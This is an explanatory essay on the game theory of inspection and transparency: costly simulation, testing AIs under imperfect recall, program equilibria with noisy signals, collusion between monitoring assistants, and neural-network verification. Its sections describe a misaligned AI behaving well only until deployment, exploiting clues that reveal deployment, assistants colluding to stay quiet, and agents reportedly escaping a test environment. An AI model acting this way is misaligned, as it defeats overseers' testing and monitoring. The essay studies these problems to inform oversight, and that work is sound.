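Both sides can lose from cheap simulation if cooperation depends on privacy. Suppose one person proposes a business to another. If the second person accepts, each makes 100, and the second person protects the profits with a four-letter password. The first person can then try to guess it. A correct guess gives the first person 200 in total and leaves the second with −10, while a wrong guess sends the first person to jail, for a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so a guess would almost certainly fail, and the business goes ahead. But if the first person can cheaply simulate the second to learn the password, stealing becomes profitable. The second person foresees this and declines, so both would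 prefer simulation to be too expensive to use.

Sometimes both sides do best when inspection has a moderate cost. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game that is unfair to the overseer if she never inspects and unfair to the agent if she always does. Either can refuse to take part, so they cooperate only if the cost leads her to inspect some of the time.

Overseers can often work out in advance whether inspection will help. When inspecting lowers the overseer's payoff only slightly and the payoffs contain no ties or other coincidences, a computer can find every equilibrium in time proportional to the number of entries in the payoff table. For games in general, the question is computationally hard.

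### When the agent's random draw stays hidden

In these games, an inspection reveals the agent's action even if the agent chooses it at random. But an agent might use a source of randomness that nobody can predict. In the 2024 sequel, an inspection reveals only the probability that the agent will take each action.

The sequel's trust game has slightly different payoffs. Bob asks Alice to lend him $100,000 and sends a robot to act for him. In thousands of dollars, each gets 20 if she trusts the robot and it cooperates. If it defects, she loses 100 and Bob gets 100. Both get 0 if she walks out, and inspection costs 2. If the robot cooperates with probability q, trusting it gives Alice

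20q − 100(1 − q) = 120q − 100.

Bob's payoff from a trusted robot is 20q + 100(1 − q) = 100 − 80q, so he wants q to be as low as Alice will accept. His reasoning goes like this:

1. If the robot always cooperates, Alice will trust it after inspecting it, and Bob will get 20.
2. If it cooperates 99% of the time, she will still trust it, because she expects to make 18.8. Bob's average rises to 20.8.
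3. Bob can continue down to 85%, where Alice makes 2 from trusting the robot and only just recovers the cost of the inspection.
4. He can go lower still, because Alice has already paid for the inspection when she decides whether to trust the robot. Trusting is better than walking out as long as q is above 100/120, or about 83.3%. With a robot that cooperates 83.5% of the time, Bob averages 33.2.
5. Alice would make only 0.2 from trusting this robot, so after paying for the inspection she would be down 1.8. She therefore doesn't inspect.
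6. If Alice doesn't inspect, Bob does best with a robot that always defects. She expects this and walks out.

Lowering the cost of inspection doesn't solve the problem, because Bob can bring Alice's gain as close to zero as he likes, so any positive cost will exceed it. Trust breaks down because Alice can't hold out for a better robot once she has inspected the one Bob sent. If she could commit, in a way Bob could see, to inspecting the robot and trusting it only if it cooperated at least 95% of the time, Bob would send one that cooperated 95% of the time. Alice would then get 12 after the cost of inspection, and Bob would get 24. But this requires Alice to make her own policy verifiable to Bob.

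### Partial trust

Alice can also do better if she has a safer way to accept Bob's offer. Kovařík and colleagues suggest that she could secretly register her business somewhere with higher taxes and more secure banks. This lowers the profits but also limits how much the robot can steal:

| | Full trust | Partial trust | Walk out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot cooperates** | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
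| **Robot defects** | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

After inspecting the robot, Alice chooses full trust over partial trust only if

20q − 100(1 − q) ≥ 10q − 25(1 − q).

This simplifies to 85q ≥ 75, so the robot must cooperate at least 75/85 of the time, or about 88.2%. If Bob goes any lower, Alice switches to partial trust and his average payoff falls from about 29.4 to 11.8. He therefore stops at 88.2%, where trusting the robot is worth about 5.9 to Alice, which is more than the cost of inspection.

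Bob can't always send this robot, because Alice would then have no reason to inspect it. In equilibrium, he sometimes sends one that always defects, and Alice sometimes skips the inspection and trusts the robot partially. With an inspection cost of 2, Bob sends the defecting robot 8% of the time and Alice inspects about 31% of the time. Alice averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2, whereas both would get 0 without inspection. The share of defecting robots is proportional to the cost of inspection, as in the original trust game.

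Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar result for a class of games with several levels of trust. The result requires some lower level to offer the overseer a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust does. Here the ratios are 10 to 25 for partial trust and 20 to 100 for full trust. The agent must also value full trust highly enough that it won't settle for a lower level.

The robot must not know how far Alice trusts it. If it did, Bob could program it to defect whenever she trusted it only partially. Partial trust would then be worthless to her, and Bob could again lower the cooperation rate under full trust to 83.3%. Kovařík and colleagues show that if an agent sees the overseer's move before acting, and never chooses an outcome that is worse for both, then learning the agent's probabilities never creates an equilibrium that is better for both.

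An overseer can sometimes do better by learning an agent's probabilities than by learning its exact action. The business partner with the password could pick it at random, and an inspection would then reveal only that every password was equally likely. Kovařík and colleagues use this to construct games in which both sides gain if the overseer can learn the agent's probabilities, but not if she can learn its exact action. They also find that inspection can help when the two sides have to coordinate on a project as well as trust each other. But there is no quick general test for whether inspection will help in a given game, and every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, including the one in which Alice walks out.

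### Testing an AI that cannot recognise a test

The overseers in these games know what the agent's designer wants. An overseer of an AI system may be unsure what the system itself is trying to achieve. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models an overseer who can test an AI before deciding whether to deploy it. The AI is either aligned, with the same preferences as the overseer, or misaligned. In each test, and again if deployed, it chooses between a good action and a bad one.

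After deployment, the overseer gets G from the good action and −1 from the bad one. A misaligned AI gets −1 from the good action and R from the bad one. Everyone gets 0 if the overseer doesn't deploy the AI, and the tests don't affect anyone's payoff.

If the AI can recognise a test, both types will behave well until deployment and the overseer will learn nothing. She therefore makes the tests look exactly like deployment and stops the AI from remembering earlier tests, either by running several copies at once or by restoring it to the same starting state before each test. Economists call this imperfect recall. Because the AI can't tell these situations apart, it must choose the good action with the same probability p in each.

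Suppose the overseer deploys the AI only if it chooses the good action in all N tests. A misaligned AI that always behaves badly is never deployed, while one that always behaves well gets −1 after deployment. In general, it passes with probability pᴺ and then averages R(1 − p) − p, so its expected payoff is

pᴺ[R − (R + 1)p].

This is highest when

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

If R is 9, for example, the results are:

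| Number of tests | Misaligned AI behaves well | Misaligned AI passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% |
| 30 | 87% | 1.6% |

Testing has two effects here, which Chen and colleagues call screening and disciplining. Screening means that the overseer finds out which type of AI she has, and disciplining means that a misaligned AI behaves better, even after deployment. As the number of tests rises, the AI behaves better in each one, but it is still more likely to fail at least one. It never behaves well more than R/(R + 1) of the time, which is 90% in this example, because if it did, deployment would be worse for it than no deployment.

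If G is 1, the overseer breaks even on a misaligned AI that behaves well half the time, so she would profit from deploying one that behaves well 90% of the time. With many tests, she can get almost that much good behaviour by setting the threshold for deployment slightly below 90% good actions, because a misaligned AI will behave just well enough to pass. If half of all AIs are misaligned, her average payoff approaches 0.9, compared with 0.5 if she could identify and reject every misaligned AI. Disciplining can improve on perfect screening in this way whenever R is greater than 1/G.

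However, the overseer must be able to commit to her rule. If misaligned AIs behave well enough to be worth deploying, she will want to deploy them whatever their test results. The tests then don't matter to a misaligned AI, so it will always behave badly. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment, the overseer can't do better than perfect screening. In this example, two tests are enough to give her the same payoff as perfect screening.

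An overseer who can't erase the AI's memory could keep it uncertain by choosing the number of tests at random. This works as well as imperfect recall if she can commit to the plan, but is useless if she can't. An AI that has passed the largest possible number of tests knows it has been deployed, so a misaligned one will behave badly. The overseer foresees this and has seen nothing but good behaviour from both types, so she is no better informed than before the tests. The table shows her best average payoff in the example as the maximum number of tests grows:

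| | Overseer can commit | Overseer cannot commit |
|---|---|---|
| **AI forgets earlier tests** | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **AI remembers earlier tests** | 0.9 | 0 |

These figures assume that a misaligned AI would rather not be deployed than be deployed and have to behave well. If it preferred deployment, the overseer could get it to behave well all the time, with or without commitment or forgetting.

### Where the assumptions fail

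All these models depend on the assumption that the agent cannot tell an inspection from the real situation, or at least cannot act on the difference. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that testing AI agents in general relies on this assumption. Kovařík and colleagues expect it to become harder to satisfy as agents become more capable and situations more complicated. Researchers now measure how often language models recognise tests.

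Chen and colleagues show that screening can still work when the AI sees clues about whether it is in a test, provided every clue appears in tests with at least some fixed probability. A misaligned AI must behave badly some of the time after at least one of the clues, or deployment wouldn't be worth it. With enough tests, that clue will come up often enough to expose the AI. This result requires commitment, and it fails if some clue appears only in deployment. An assistant might have such a clue if it could confirm that a payment had reached a real bank.

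The overseer also has to be able to recognise bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues say that a mathematical proof, for example, is easy to check, while long-term planning is harder to judge and to simulate. They suspect that the most valuable tasks will often be the hardest to test. Their model also requires tests to have no real consequences, which wasn't true when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face.

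Deployment happens only once in the model, but a real system may handle millions of requests. If a single bad action were enough to achieve its aim, the system could behave well almost every time and would probably pass any practical number of tests. Chen and colleagues add that a misaligned AI may be less disciplined if it expects the overseer to replace it with another AI that has similar goals, because it would then lose less by failing a test. They also note that repeatedly running an AI with altered memories might be unethical if AI systems have welfare.

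Inspection is also less reliable in practice than in the models. Bobble could give Alice fake code, or change the assistant after she inspects it. Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulation is perfectly accurate and captures everything relevant about the agent, and that only the overseer can run one. If each side could simulate the other, they would face the circularity that the grounded program was designed to avoid.

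## What partial information about a policy can support

In these games, Alice learns from an inspection exactly what the assistant will do, or exactly how likely each action is. In practice she will usually have weaker evidence, such as test results or a resemblance to an assistant she trusts. Programs can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma if they can read each other, but not if they know nothing about each other. Between these extremes, the slightest imperfection in the information removes the benefit of openness in some models, while in others a very poor signal is enough to preserve it.

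### Beliefs in place of source code

In Duclaux and colleagues' version of the program game, each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's text. A transparency map determines which belief. Write τ₁(p₂) for the belief that player 1's program receives when player 2 submits p₂. The first designer's payoff is then

u₁(p₁(τ₁(p₂)), p₂(τ₂(p₁))).

Maps that reveal nothing reduce this to the base game, and maps that identify every program recover the game with readable source code.

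Between these extremes, a lot depends on whether a designer can change what their program does without changing what the other side observes. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program p they might submit, every belief μ that p might receive and every action x, there is a program p′ such that:

- the other player's program receives the same belief about p′ as about p
- p′ takes action x when it receives μ.

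Suppose Alice can read all but one line of a million-line program, and the hidden line runs last and can replace the output. By editing that line, Bobble can make the program output anything without changing any of the code Alice can read.

### Why undetectable deviations restore the base game

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. "Pure" means that the designers choose their programs, and the players choose their actions, without randomizing.

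To see why, suppose that programs p₁ and p₂ are in equilibrium and take actions a₁ and a₂.

1. Let x be player 1's best response to a₂ in the base game, and let μ be the belief that p₁ receives about p₂.
2. Since player 1 has undetectable deviations, some program p′ looks the same as p₁ to player 2 and takes action x when it receives μ.
3. If designer 1 submits p′ instead, p₂ receives the same belief as before and still takes action a₂. Designer 1 therefore gets u₁(x, a₂).
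4. Since p₁ and p₂ are in equilibrium, this can't be more than u₁(a₁, a₂), so a₁ is also a best response to a₂.
5. The same argument shows that a₂ is a best response to a₁, so the two actions form a Nash equilibrium.

Conversely, the two designers can reproduce any pure Nash equilibrium of the base game by each submitting a program that always takes that designer's equilibrium action. Neither program reacts to anything, so a designer who deviates changes only their own action and can't gain.

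In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. So if one line of a million-line program can override the rest, two designers who can read all the other lines of each other's code are no better off than two who can read nothing. Duclaux and colleagues compare the theorem to a principle from Holmström's work on contracts that an extra signal helps an employer only if it reveals something about the worker's action that the results don't.

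The theorem doesn't cover designers who choose their programs at random, because the replacement p′ is only required to take the desired action when it receives one particular belief. An opponent who randomizes can produce several beliefs, and p′ might do worse than p₁ on the others. The condition is also demanding, because the programs that look the same to the other player must include at least one for each action. If every program produces a different belief, nobody has undetectable deviations.

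### What testing can restrain

Steps 1 to 4 use only player 1's undetectable deviations, so they also apply when just one side can deviate unseen. Alice is in this position if she tests Bobble's assistant and knows nothing else about it.

Suppose Alice sends the assistant 1,000 test requests and then gives it access to her account. If the assistant can tell the real request from the tests, Bobble can replace an honest assistant with one that gives the same answers to the tests and then steals the money. Bobble's action in any pure equilibrium must therefore be a best response to Alice's. Its best response to trust is theft, so there is no pure equilibrium in which Alice trusts the assistant and it cooperates, however many tests she sends.

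But if the real request looks to the assistant exactly like one of the tests, Bobble can't change its response to one without changing its response to the other.

Alice could also draw her tests at random from the kinds of request the assistant will receive. Any theft on those requests would then have some chance of being caught, but rare thefts would be easy to miss. An assistant that steals on one request in 10,000 would pass 1,000 such tests about 90% of the time.

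### The threshold experiment

Undetectable deviations are an extreme case, so Duclaux and colleagues also measured what happens as programs learn more about each other. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma and the same library of eight programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD.

Programs written to read an opponent's code need a rule for acting on a belief about which opponent they face. Under one such rule, a program considers each opponent it might be facing and works out what it would do if it were certain of facing that one. It then adds up the probabilities of the opponents with which it would cooperate, and cooperates if the total is at least α, its caution level. A program that believes there is a 70% chance of facing such an opponent will cooperate if α is 0.6 but not if α is 0.8. This makes DUPOC exploitable, because it may cooperate when the actual opponent is an unlikely one that it would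 defect against if it were certain of facing it.

The beliefs come from two kinds of signal. Under behavioural signals, two programs are similar if they take the same action against most of the library. Under syntactic signals, they are similar if few edits would turn one program's code structure into the other's. In both cases, a program assigns the highest probability to its actual opponent and less to programs that are less similar to that opponent.

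The transparency level t is the share of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity that the signal removes. To calculate it, the researchers treat the signal as a single program drawn at random from the belief. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so a level of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits. They varied t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and computed the equilibria at each level. The table shows the lowest level at which full cooperation is an equilibrium:

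| Caution level | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency (t) rises. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection. At t = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread ended up fully cooperative. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no simulated population ended there at or above the 0.48 threshold.

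Below the threshold, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were three narrow ranges of behavioural transparency, such as 0.13 to 0.15 at a caution level of 0.8. In these ranges, populations cycled among four programs, and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

A library of two programs, DUPOC and DefectBot, shows how such a jump can arise. Suppose the signal assigns probability b to the actual opponent and 1 − b to the other program, with b above 1/2. When two DUPOCs meet, each cooperates only if b is at least α, so if α is 0.8, they defect until b reaches 0.8 and then always cooperate. If one designer switches to DefectBot at that point, the signal assigns DUPOC a probability of only 0.2, so the other program defects. The required transparency level is 0.28 when α is 0.8 and 0.53 when α is 0.9. When α is 1, cooperation requires certainty about the opponent.

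### How far the thresholds generalise

The experiment with partial transparency covers only these eight programs. Duclaux and colleagues tried other libraries only with full transparency. They also leave open whether making signals more informative always preserves the outcomes that were possible before.

The outcomes of two pairings in the library depend on the open question about the length of proofs. The thresholds assume that DUPOC's searches fail in these pairings. If the searches succeed, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, disappear as transparency rises, and then return.

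The thresholds also depend on how the programs use their beliefs. Each program always produces the same belief, and in this experiment no two programs produce the same one unless t is 0. A designer could therefore write a program that cooperates only if it receives the exact belief that a copy of itself would produce. It would work like the exact-match program, and two copies could sustain cooperation at t = 0.01, but the library contains no such program. The theorem about undetectable deviations explains the defection at t = 0, but between 0 and the threshold, cooperation fails because these eight programs ignore small differences between beliefs.

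Real signals are usually noisy, so the same program may look different at different times, and a program can't rely on recognising an exact belief. Economists have studied this kind of noise since the 1990s.

### Bagwell's noisy leader

In the commitment game, if the overseer can't see the agent's action, the agent picks L, the overseer responds with D, and the agent gets 1. If she can see the action, the agent picks R, she responds with U, and the agent gets 2. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens to this kind of advantage if the observer occasionally makes a mistake.

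Suppose the overseer receives a report of the agent's action that has a small probability of being wrong. In an equilibrium where the agent was certain to pick R, the overseer would know this without the report, so she would treat a report of L as an error and still respond with U. The agent could then switch to L and get a payoff of 3. In the only pure equilibrium, the agent picks L and the overseer ignores the report and picks D, as she would if she had seen nothing. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first.

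Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. Suppose the overseer always responds to a report of R with U, and responds to a report of L with U with probability y. By picking R instead of L, the agent gives up 1 but raises the probability of U by (1 − 2ε)(1 − y). Getting U instead of D is worth 2 to the agent, so it is indifferent when

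2(1 − 2ε)(1 − y) = 1.

With ε at 1%, y is about 49%. If the agent picks L about 0.5% of the time, a report of L is twice as likely to be false as true. After such a report, U and D give the overseer the same expected payoff, so she is willing to randomise. The agent then averages about 1.99, almost what it would get with perfect observation. In a third equilibrium the agent nearly always picks L, but van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players choose between equilibria selects the one favouring the leader.

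*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) reaches a similar conclusion for games with more players. Except in games with special coincidences in the payoffs, small noise always preserves at least one outcome that was possible under perfect observation, though not necessarily all of them.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions on students in Berlin. The leader in their game has the same payoffs as the agent in the commitment game, on a different scale. With 1% noise, 13 of 20 leaders chose the action equivalent to R in the first round and 19 did so in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a separate session of ten rounds, also with 10% noise, it rose from 3 to 9 of 11 leaders.

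Followers mostly acted as if the report were true. When it indicated that the leader had committed, they ignored it in only 16 of 212 cases. Leaders learned that commitment worked, so experienced players behaved much as van Damme and Hurkens predicted. The sessions were small, and followers rarely received a report that the leader had not committed, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they randomised as predicted.

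Costly observation can have the same effect as noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower must pay even a small amount to see the leader's action, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the action were hidden. Here too, commitment regains its value when players are less than fully rational. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) studies contests in which the follower can pay for a more precise signal, and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. Alice's costly inspections also relied on randomisation, since she would never have paid to inspect an assistant that was certain to cooperate.

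### Responding to a signal that brings no news

Bagwell's overseer chooses her action after she receives the report, and she has no reason to act on a report that can't change her beliefs. A program's designer can instead fix its response to the signal in advance, so the program will react even if everyone already knows which opponent to expect.

Suppose two designers can each submit a program called Matcher. Before the game, a mediator labels each program "Matcher" or "other". Each label is wrong with probability ε, and the errors are independent. Matcher cooperates if its opponent's label is "Matcher" and defects otherwise.

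When two Matchers meet, each cooperates with probability 1 − ε, so each designer averages 2(1 − ε). A designer who submits anything else gets at most 3ε, because Matcher cooperates with their program only when its label is wrong. Two Matchers are therefore in equilibrium if

2(1 − ε) ≥ 3ε,

which means that ε can be as high as 40%. This is the condition for Gauthier's constrained maximisers when everyone else is constrained. If the mediator thinks each label equally likely to apply, a label that is wrong 40% of the time provides only about 0.03 bits of information. The equilibrium is pure, in the sense that neither designer randomises, and noise reduces the amount of cooperation without eliminating it.

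By contrast, readers of the million-line program learn an enormous amount about it but can't see the one line that controls what it does. The amount of information therefore doesn't determine whether cooperation is possible. A little is enough if the information changes whenever a program starts defecting and the other program is bound to respond to that change.

### Programs that know only how similar they are

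*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, develops this idea without a mediator who recognises a particular program. Each program receives one number, a noisy measure of how much it differs from its opponent.

In the simplest example, a program consists of a threshold θ. It receives a number and cooperates if that number is at most θ. The number is the difference between the two programs' thresholds plus random noise, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 and separately for each program.

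If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. If one designer lowers their threshold by a small amount δ, their program cooperates with probability 1 − 2δ, because the measured difference rises by δ and the threshold falls by δ. The other program cooperates with probability 1 − δ. With the payoffs used here, the designer gains 2δ by cooperating less but loses 3δ because the other program cooperates less. Lowering the threshold therefore leaves the designer worse off, and raising it only makes the programs less similar.

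Widening the range of the noise doesn't affect this result, as long as the thresholds rise with it. There are also equilibria with less cooperation. Any threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium if both designers choose it. For example, two programs with a threshold of 0.5 cooperate half the time. If both thresholds are 0 or lower, both programs always defect.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove a folk theorem for such signals. Any outcome that gives each player more than their minimax payoff is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. The measure can be as simple as 0 if both designers submit the intended programs and 1 otherwise, which amounts to a third party running the exact-match test. If the measure is constant, the only equilibria are those of the base game.

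Unlike full transparency, a more natural measure of the difference between programs can also narrow down the equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, under assumptions that include copies having the lowest measured difference, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. If one player got less, that player could gain by submitting a copy of the other's program.

Neural networks were also trained to play a more complicated version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which full cooperation gave a payoff of −1 and full defection −5. When each network only learned to respond to the other, all 26 runs ended close to mutual defection. When each network was first trained to do well against its own copy and against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, with an average payoff of about −2.77 across all 28. Cooperation was almost complete after this initial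 training and then partly broke down. The equilibria can therefore be learned, but this method doesn't reliably find the best one.

### Translucent players

Gauthier's word "translucent" also appears in a branch of game theory that drops the assumption that a player can change strategy without affecting anyone else's. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) allow a player to believe that if she switched strategies, the others might notice and switch too. They then work out which strategies are consistent with each player being rational and believing that the others would stay rational even if she switched. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) places such players between the players of ordinary game theory, who choose independently, and players whose choices others always predict correctly.

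*Translucent Players* (2014), by Capraro and Halpern, applies the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a player thinks that the other will cooperate with probability q, but will notice a plan to defect with probability d and defect in response. With the payoffs used here, cooperating yields 3q − 1 and defecting yields 3q(1 − d). Cooperation is therefore at least as good if

3dq ≥ 1.

If the other player is otherwise certain to cooperate, a one-in-three chance of being noticed is enough to sustain cooperation. The chance has to be higher if the other player is less reliable. Mutual defection is an equilibrium whatever the chance of being noticed.

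As with Matcher, moderate opacity weakens the incentive to cooperate without removing it. But Capraro and Halpern only make an assumption about how players believe others would respond to a deviation. They don't require anyone to show that the other player really would notice and retaliate. Bagwell's overseer wouldn't retaliate, because she would dismiss the warning as an error.

Similarity can play the same role. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) studies language models that are told how similar they are to other players, and proposes an equilibrium concept based on their reasoning. An agent considering a change of strategy treats its own change as evidence that similar agents will make the same one. At a similarity of 0, the equilibria are the symmetric Nash equilibria, in which all players use the same strategy. At a similarity of 1, agents must play the best strategy they could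 all share.

Suppose we interpret similarity as the probability s that when one agent switches its action, the other does too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that abandons mutual cooperation then expects 3(1 − s) instead of 2, so mutual cooperation is stable if s is at least 1/3. If s is above 1/3, mutual defection is not stable, because an agent that switches to cooperation expects 3s − 1, which is more than the 0 it gets from mutual defection.

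Suppose two agents know only that they belong to the same model family. Agents that treat their own choices as evidence, as an evidential decision theorist does in Newcomb's problem, might cooperate. The designers' point of view can lead to a different answer. If each designer can train an agent to defect without leaving the family, both designers have undetectable deviations, and the theorem rules out cooperation in a pure equilibrium. Family membership supports cooperation only if the designers can't or don't make that change.

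### When the cooperating programs are colluding

Duclaux and colleagues studied partial transparency because they worry about AI systems cooperating too much. Some proposals for controlling AI systems rely on the systems to criticise or monitor one another, and these fail if the systems collude. In debate, for example, two systems argue opposing sides so that a human can judge between them.

Suppose Alice hires a second assistant to check Bobble's, and each can report the other for misconduct. If each gains by reporting but both do better when neither reports, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which "cooperate" means keeping quiet. The thresholds in the experiment then mark where collusion becomes self-sustaining. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, Alice would want to keep the assistants' knowledge of each other below 0.48.

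Duclaux and colleagues therefore propose that designers control what agents can learn about one another. They expect transparency to have a similar effect on advanced language models, but their evidence comes from eight small programs. They also point to the attack on Hugging Face, in which some of OpenAI's agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. That behaviour fits their concern, but it doesn't show that the agents cooperated because they could predict one another.

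Making an agent transparent to its overseer can conflict with keeping it opaque to other agents. If Bobble publishes its assistant's code to reassure Alice, the checking assistant can read it too. A short proof that the assistant will keep quiet about a colleague who does the same is a useful warning to Alice, but colluding programs such as DUPOC also search for such proofs.

Alice can avoid some of this by having Bobble show the code only to her. In the model, each observer has their own transparency map, so one can learn a lot while another learns nothing. Keeping information from one observer is harder when the two assistants are copies of the same AI model, because each can learn about the other by considering what it would do itself. Using a checker from a different model family would help by reducing the similarity, as long as the assistants couldn't communicate.

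Alice could also use a wrapper to make the checker report every theft it detects, whatever it knows about the other assistant. The checker would then act as DefectBot in this game. Bobble's assistant would gain nothing by reading the checker's code and proving that it always defects, because DUPOC and every other unexploitable program will defect against it. Alice could then publish the checker's policy without making collusion any easier.

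## What can be verified about a neural network's policy

Most of the programs described so far are a few lines long, and someone wrote each line for a reason. Bobble's assistant is more likely to be a neural network. To make one, a computer adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. If Bobble gave Alice every weight, she would have the complete program and could run it on any input, but she still wouldn't know its policy.

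### Why the weights are not enough

A language model that reads 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs, so nobody can try them all. CooperateBot may have as many, but a one-line proof covers every one. Similarly, FairBot's text includes the condition on which it acts, and a programmer can supply a loop invariant for Necula's checker because they know why the loop works. Training produces weights that work without an explanation of why they do, so Alice has nothing to base a proof on.

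Even small networks can contain very hard problems. A typical neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the total z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This function is known as ReLU(z). Now take the logical clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", where each variable is 1 if true and 0 if false. The number of true parts is x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃, so a neuron that computes

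ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. A network with one such neuron for each clause can count the false clauses in a long formula. Asking whether the count is ever 0 is then the same as asking whether the formula has a solution. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to consider, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula. No general method for verifying networks can therefore be fast on all of them unless it also solves this famous problem.

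### What verification tools can prove

A verification tool takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It reports that the condition holds for every input in the set, gives an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

Suppose a network's input x is between −1 and 1, and its output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Alice wants to know that the output never exceeds 1.5. A verification tool first calculates that each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2, which doesn't settle the question. The tool then splits the inputs into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0. The total is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the claim.

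Every neuron that is on for some inputs in the set and off for others can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. The best tools compute tighter ranges so they have to split into cases far less often.

An annual competition measures how far this gets. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Eleven teams entered, compared with eight in the previous year's contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The table shows the winner's results on some of the 2026 benchmarks:

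| Networks | Weights in each | Proved | Counterexample | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Tools for verifying the collision-avoidance networks have improved a lot. Some of the original attempts took days or never finished, but in 2026 three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes per question.

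How hard a network is to verify depends on its design as well as its size. The contest's winner settled every question about the image classifier with 138 million weights, but failed to settle more than a third of the questions about transformers 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The contest's transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify.

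Most of these properties are also much narrower than the ones Alice cares about. A typical property of an image classifier is that it gives the right answer for every image that differs from one particular photograph by at most 1/255 in each colour value, and each photograph needs a separate proof. Some benchmarks cover every state a system might be in, but those systems are small. One set of controllers has between two and six inputs and at most 4,000 weights, and the winner settled all 12 questions about it.

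The sentence classifiers are the closest of these to a chatbot. One is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns the sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the classifier assigns the list to one of two classes. The tools check whether the classifier gives the right answer throughout a box of such lists that contains several rewordings of one sentence. The classifier fails somewhere in the box in 61% of cases. Even where it succeeds, the proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers, and doesn't guarantee that every rewording falls inside the box.

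Alice would first have to turn "never steals" into a condition on numbers. She can do this for the amount and recipient of a payment, but a wrapper can already enforce a rule about those without any proof about the network. Unlike a wrapper, verification can establish whether the network would have obeyed the rule without enforcement.

### Equivalent networks and unreliable verifiers

One of the contest's benchmarks, Relusplitter, takes a network and produces another that gives the same outputs but is harder to verify. It does so by turning neurons that are always on or always off into ones that switch. Here is a simple illustration of how this can happen. For any numbers z and c,

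z = c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z).

If z is between 1 and 3, a tool can handle the left side without splitting it into cases. With c = 2, the right side has the same value but contains two neurons that switch on and off. The two best tools settled all 120 Relusplitter questions, while another, NNV, settled only 57. As with `contrary` and CooperateBot, a rewrite that changes no outputs can determine whether a particular verifier succeeds. Bobble could instead look for an equivalent network that is easier to verify.

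Alice could use a tool to confirm that the two versions agree. The contest's new format allows a property to involve several networks, or several runs of one network, neither of which the old format could express. People can therefore write properties that compare two situations, such as "the assistant gives the same advice whether or not Alice is watching".

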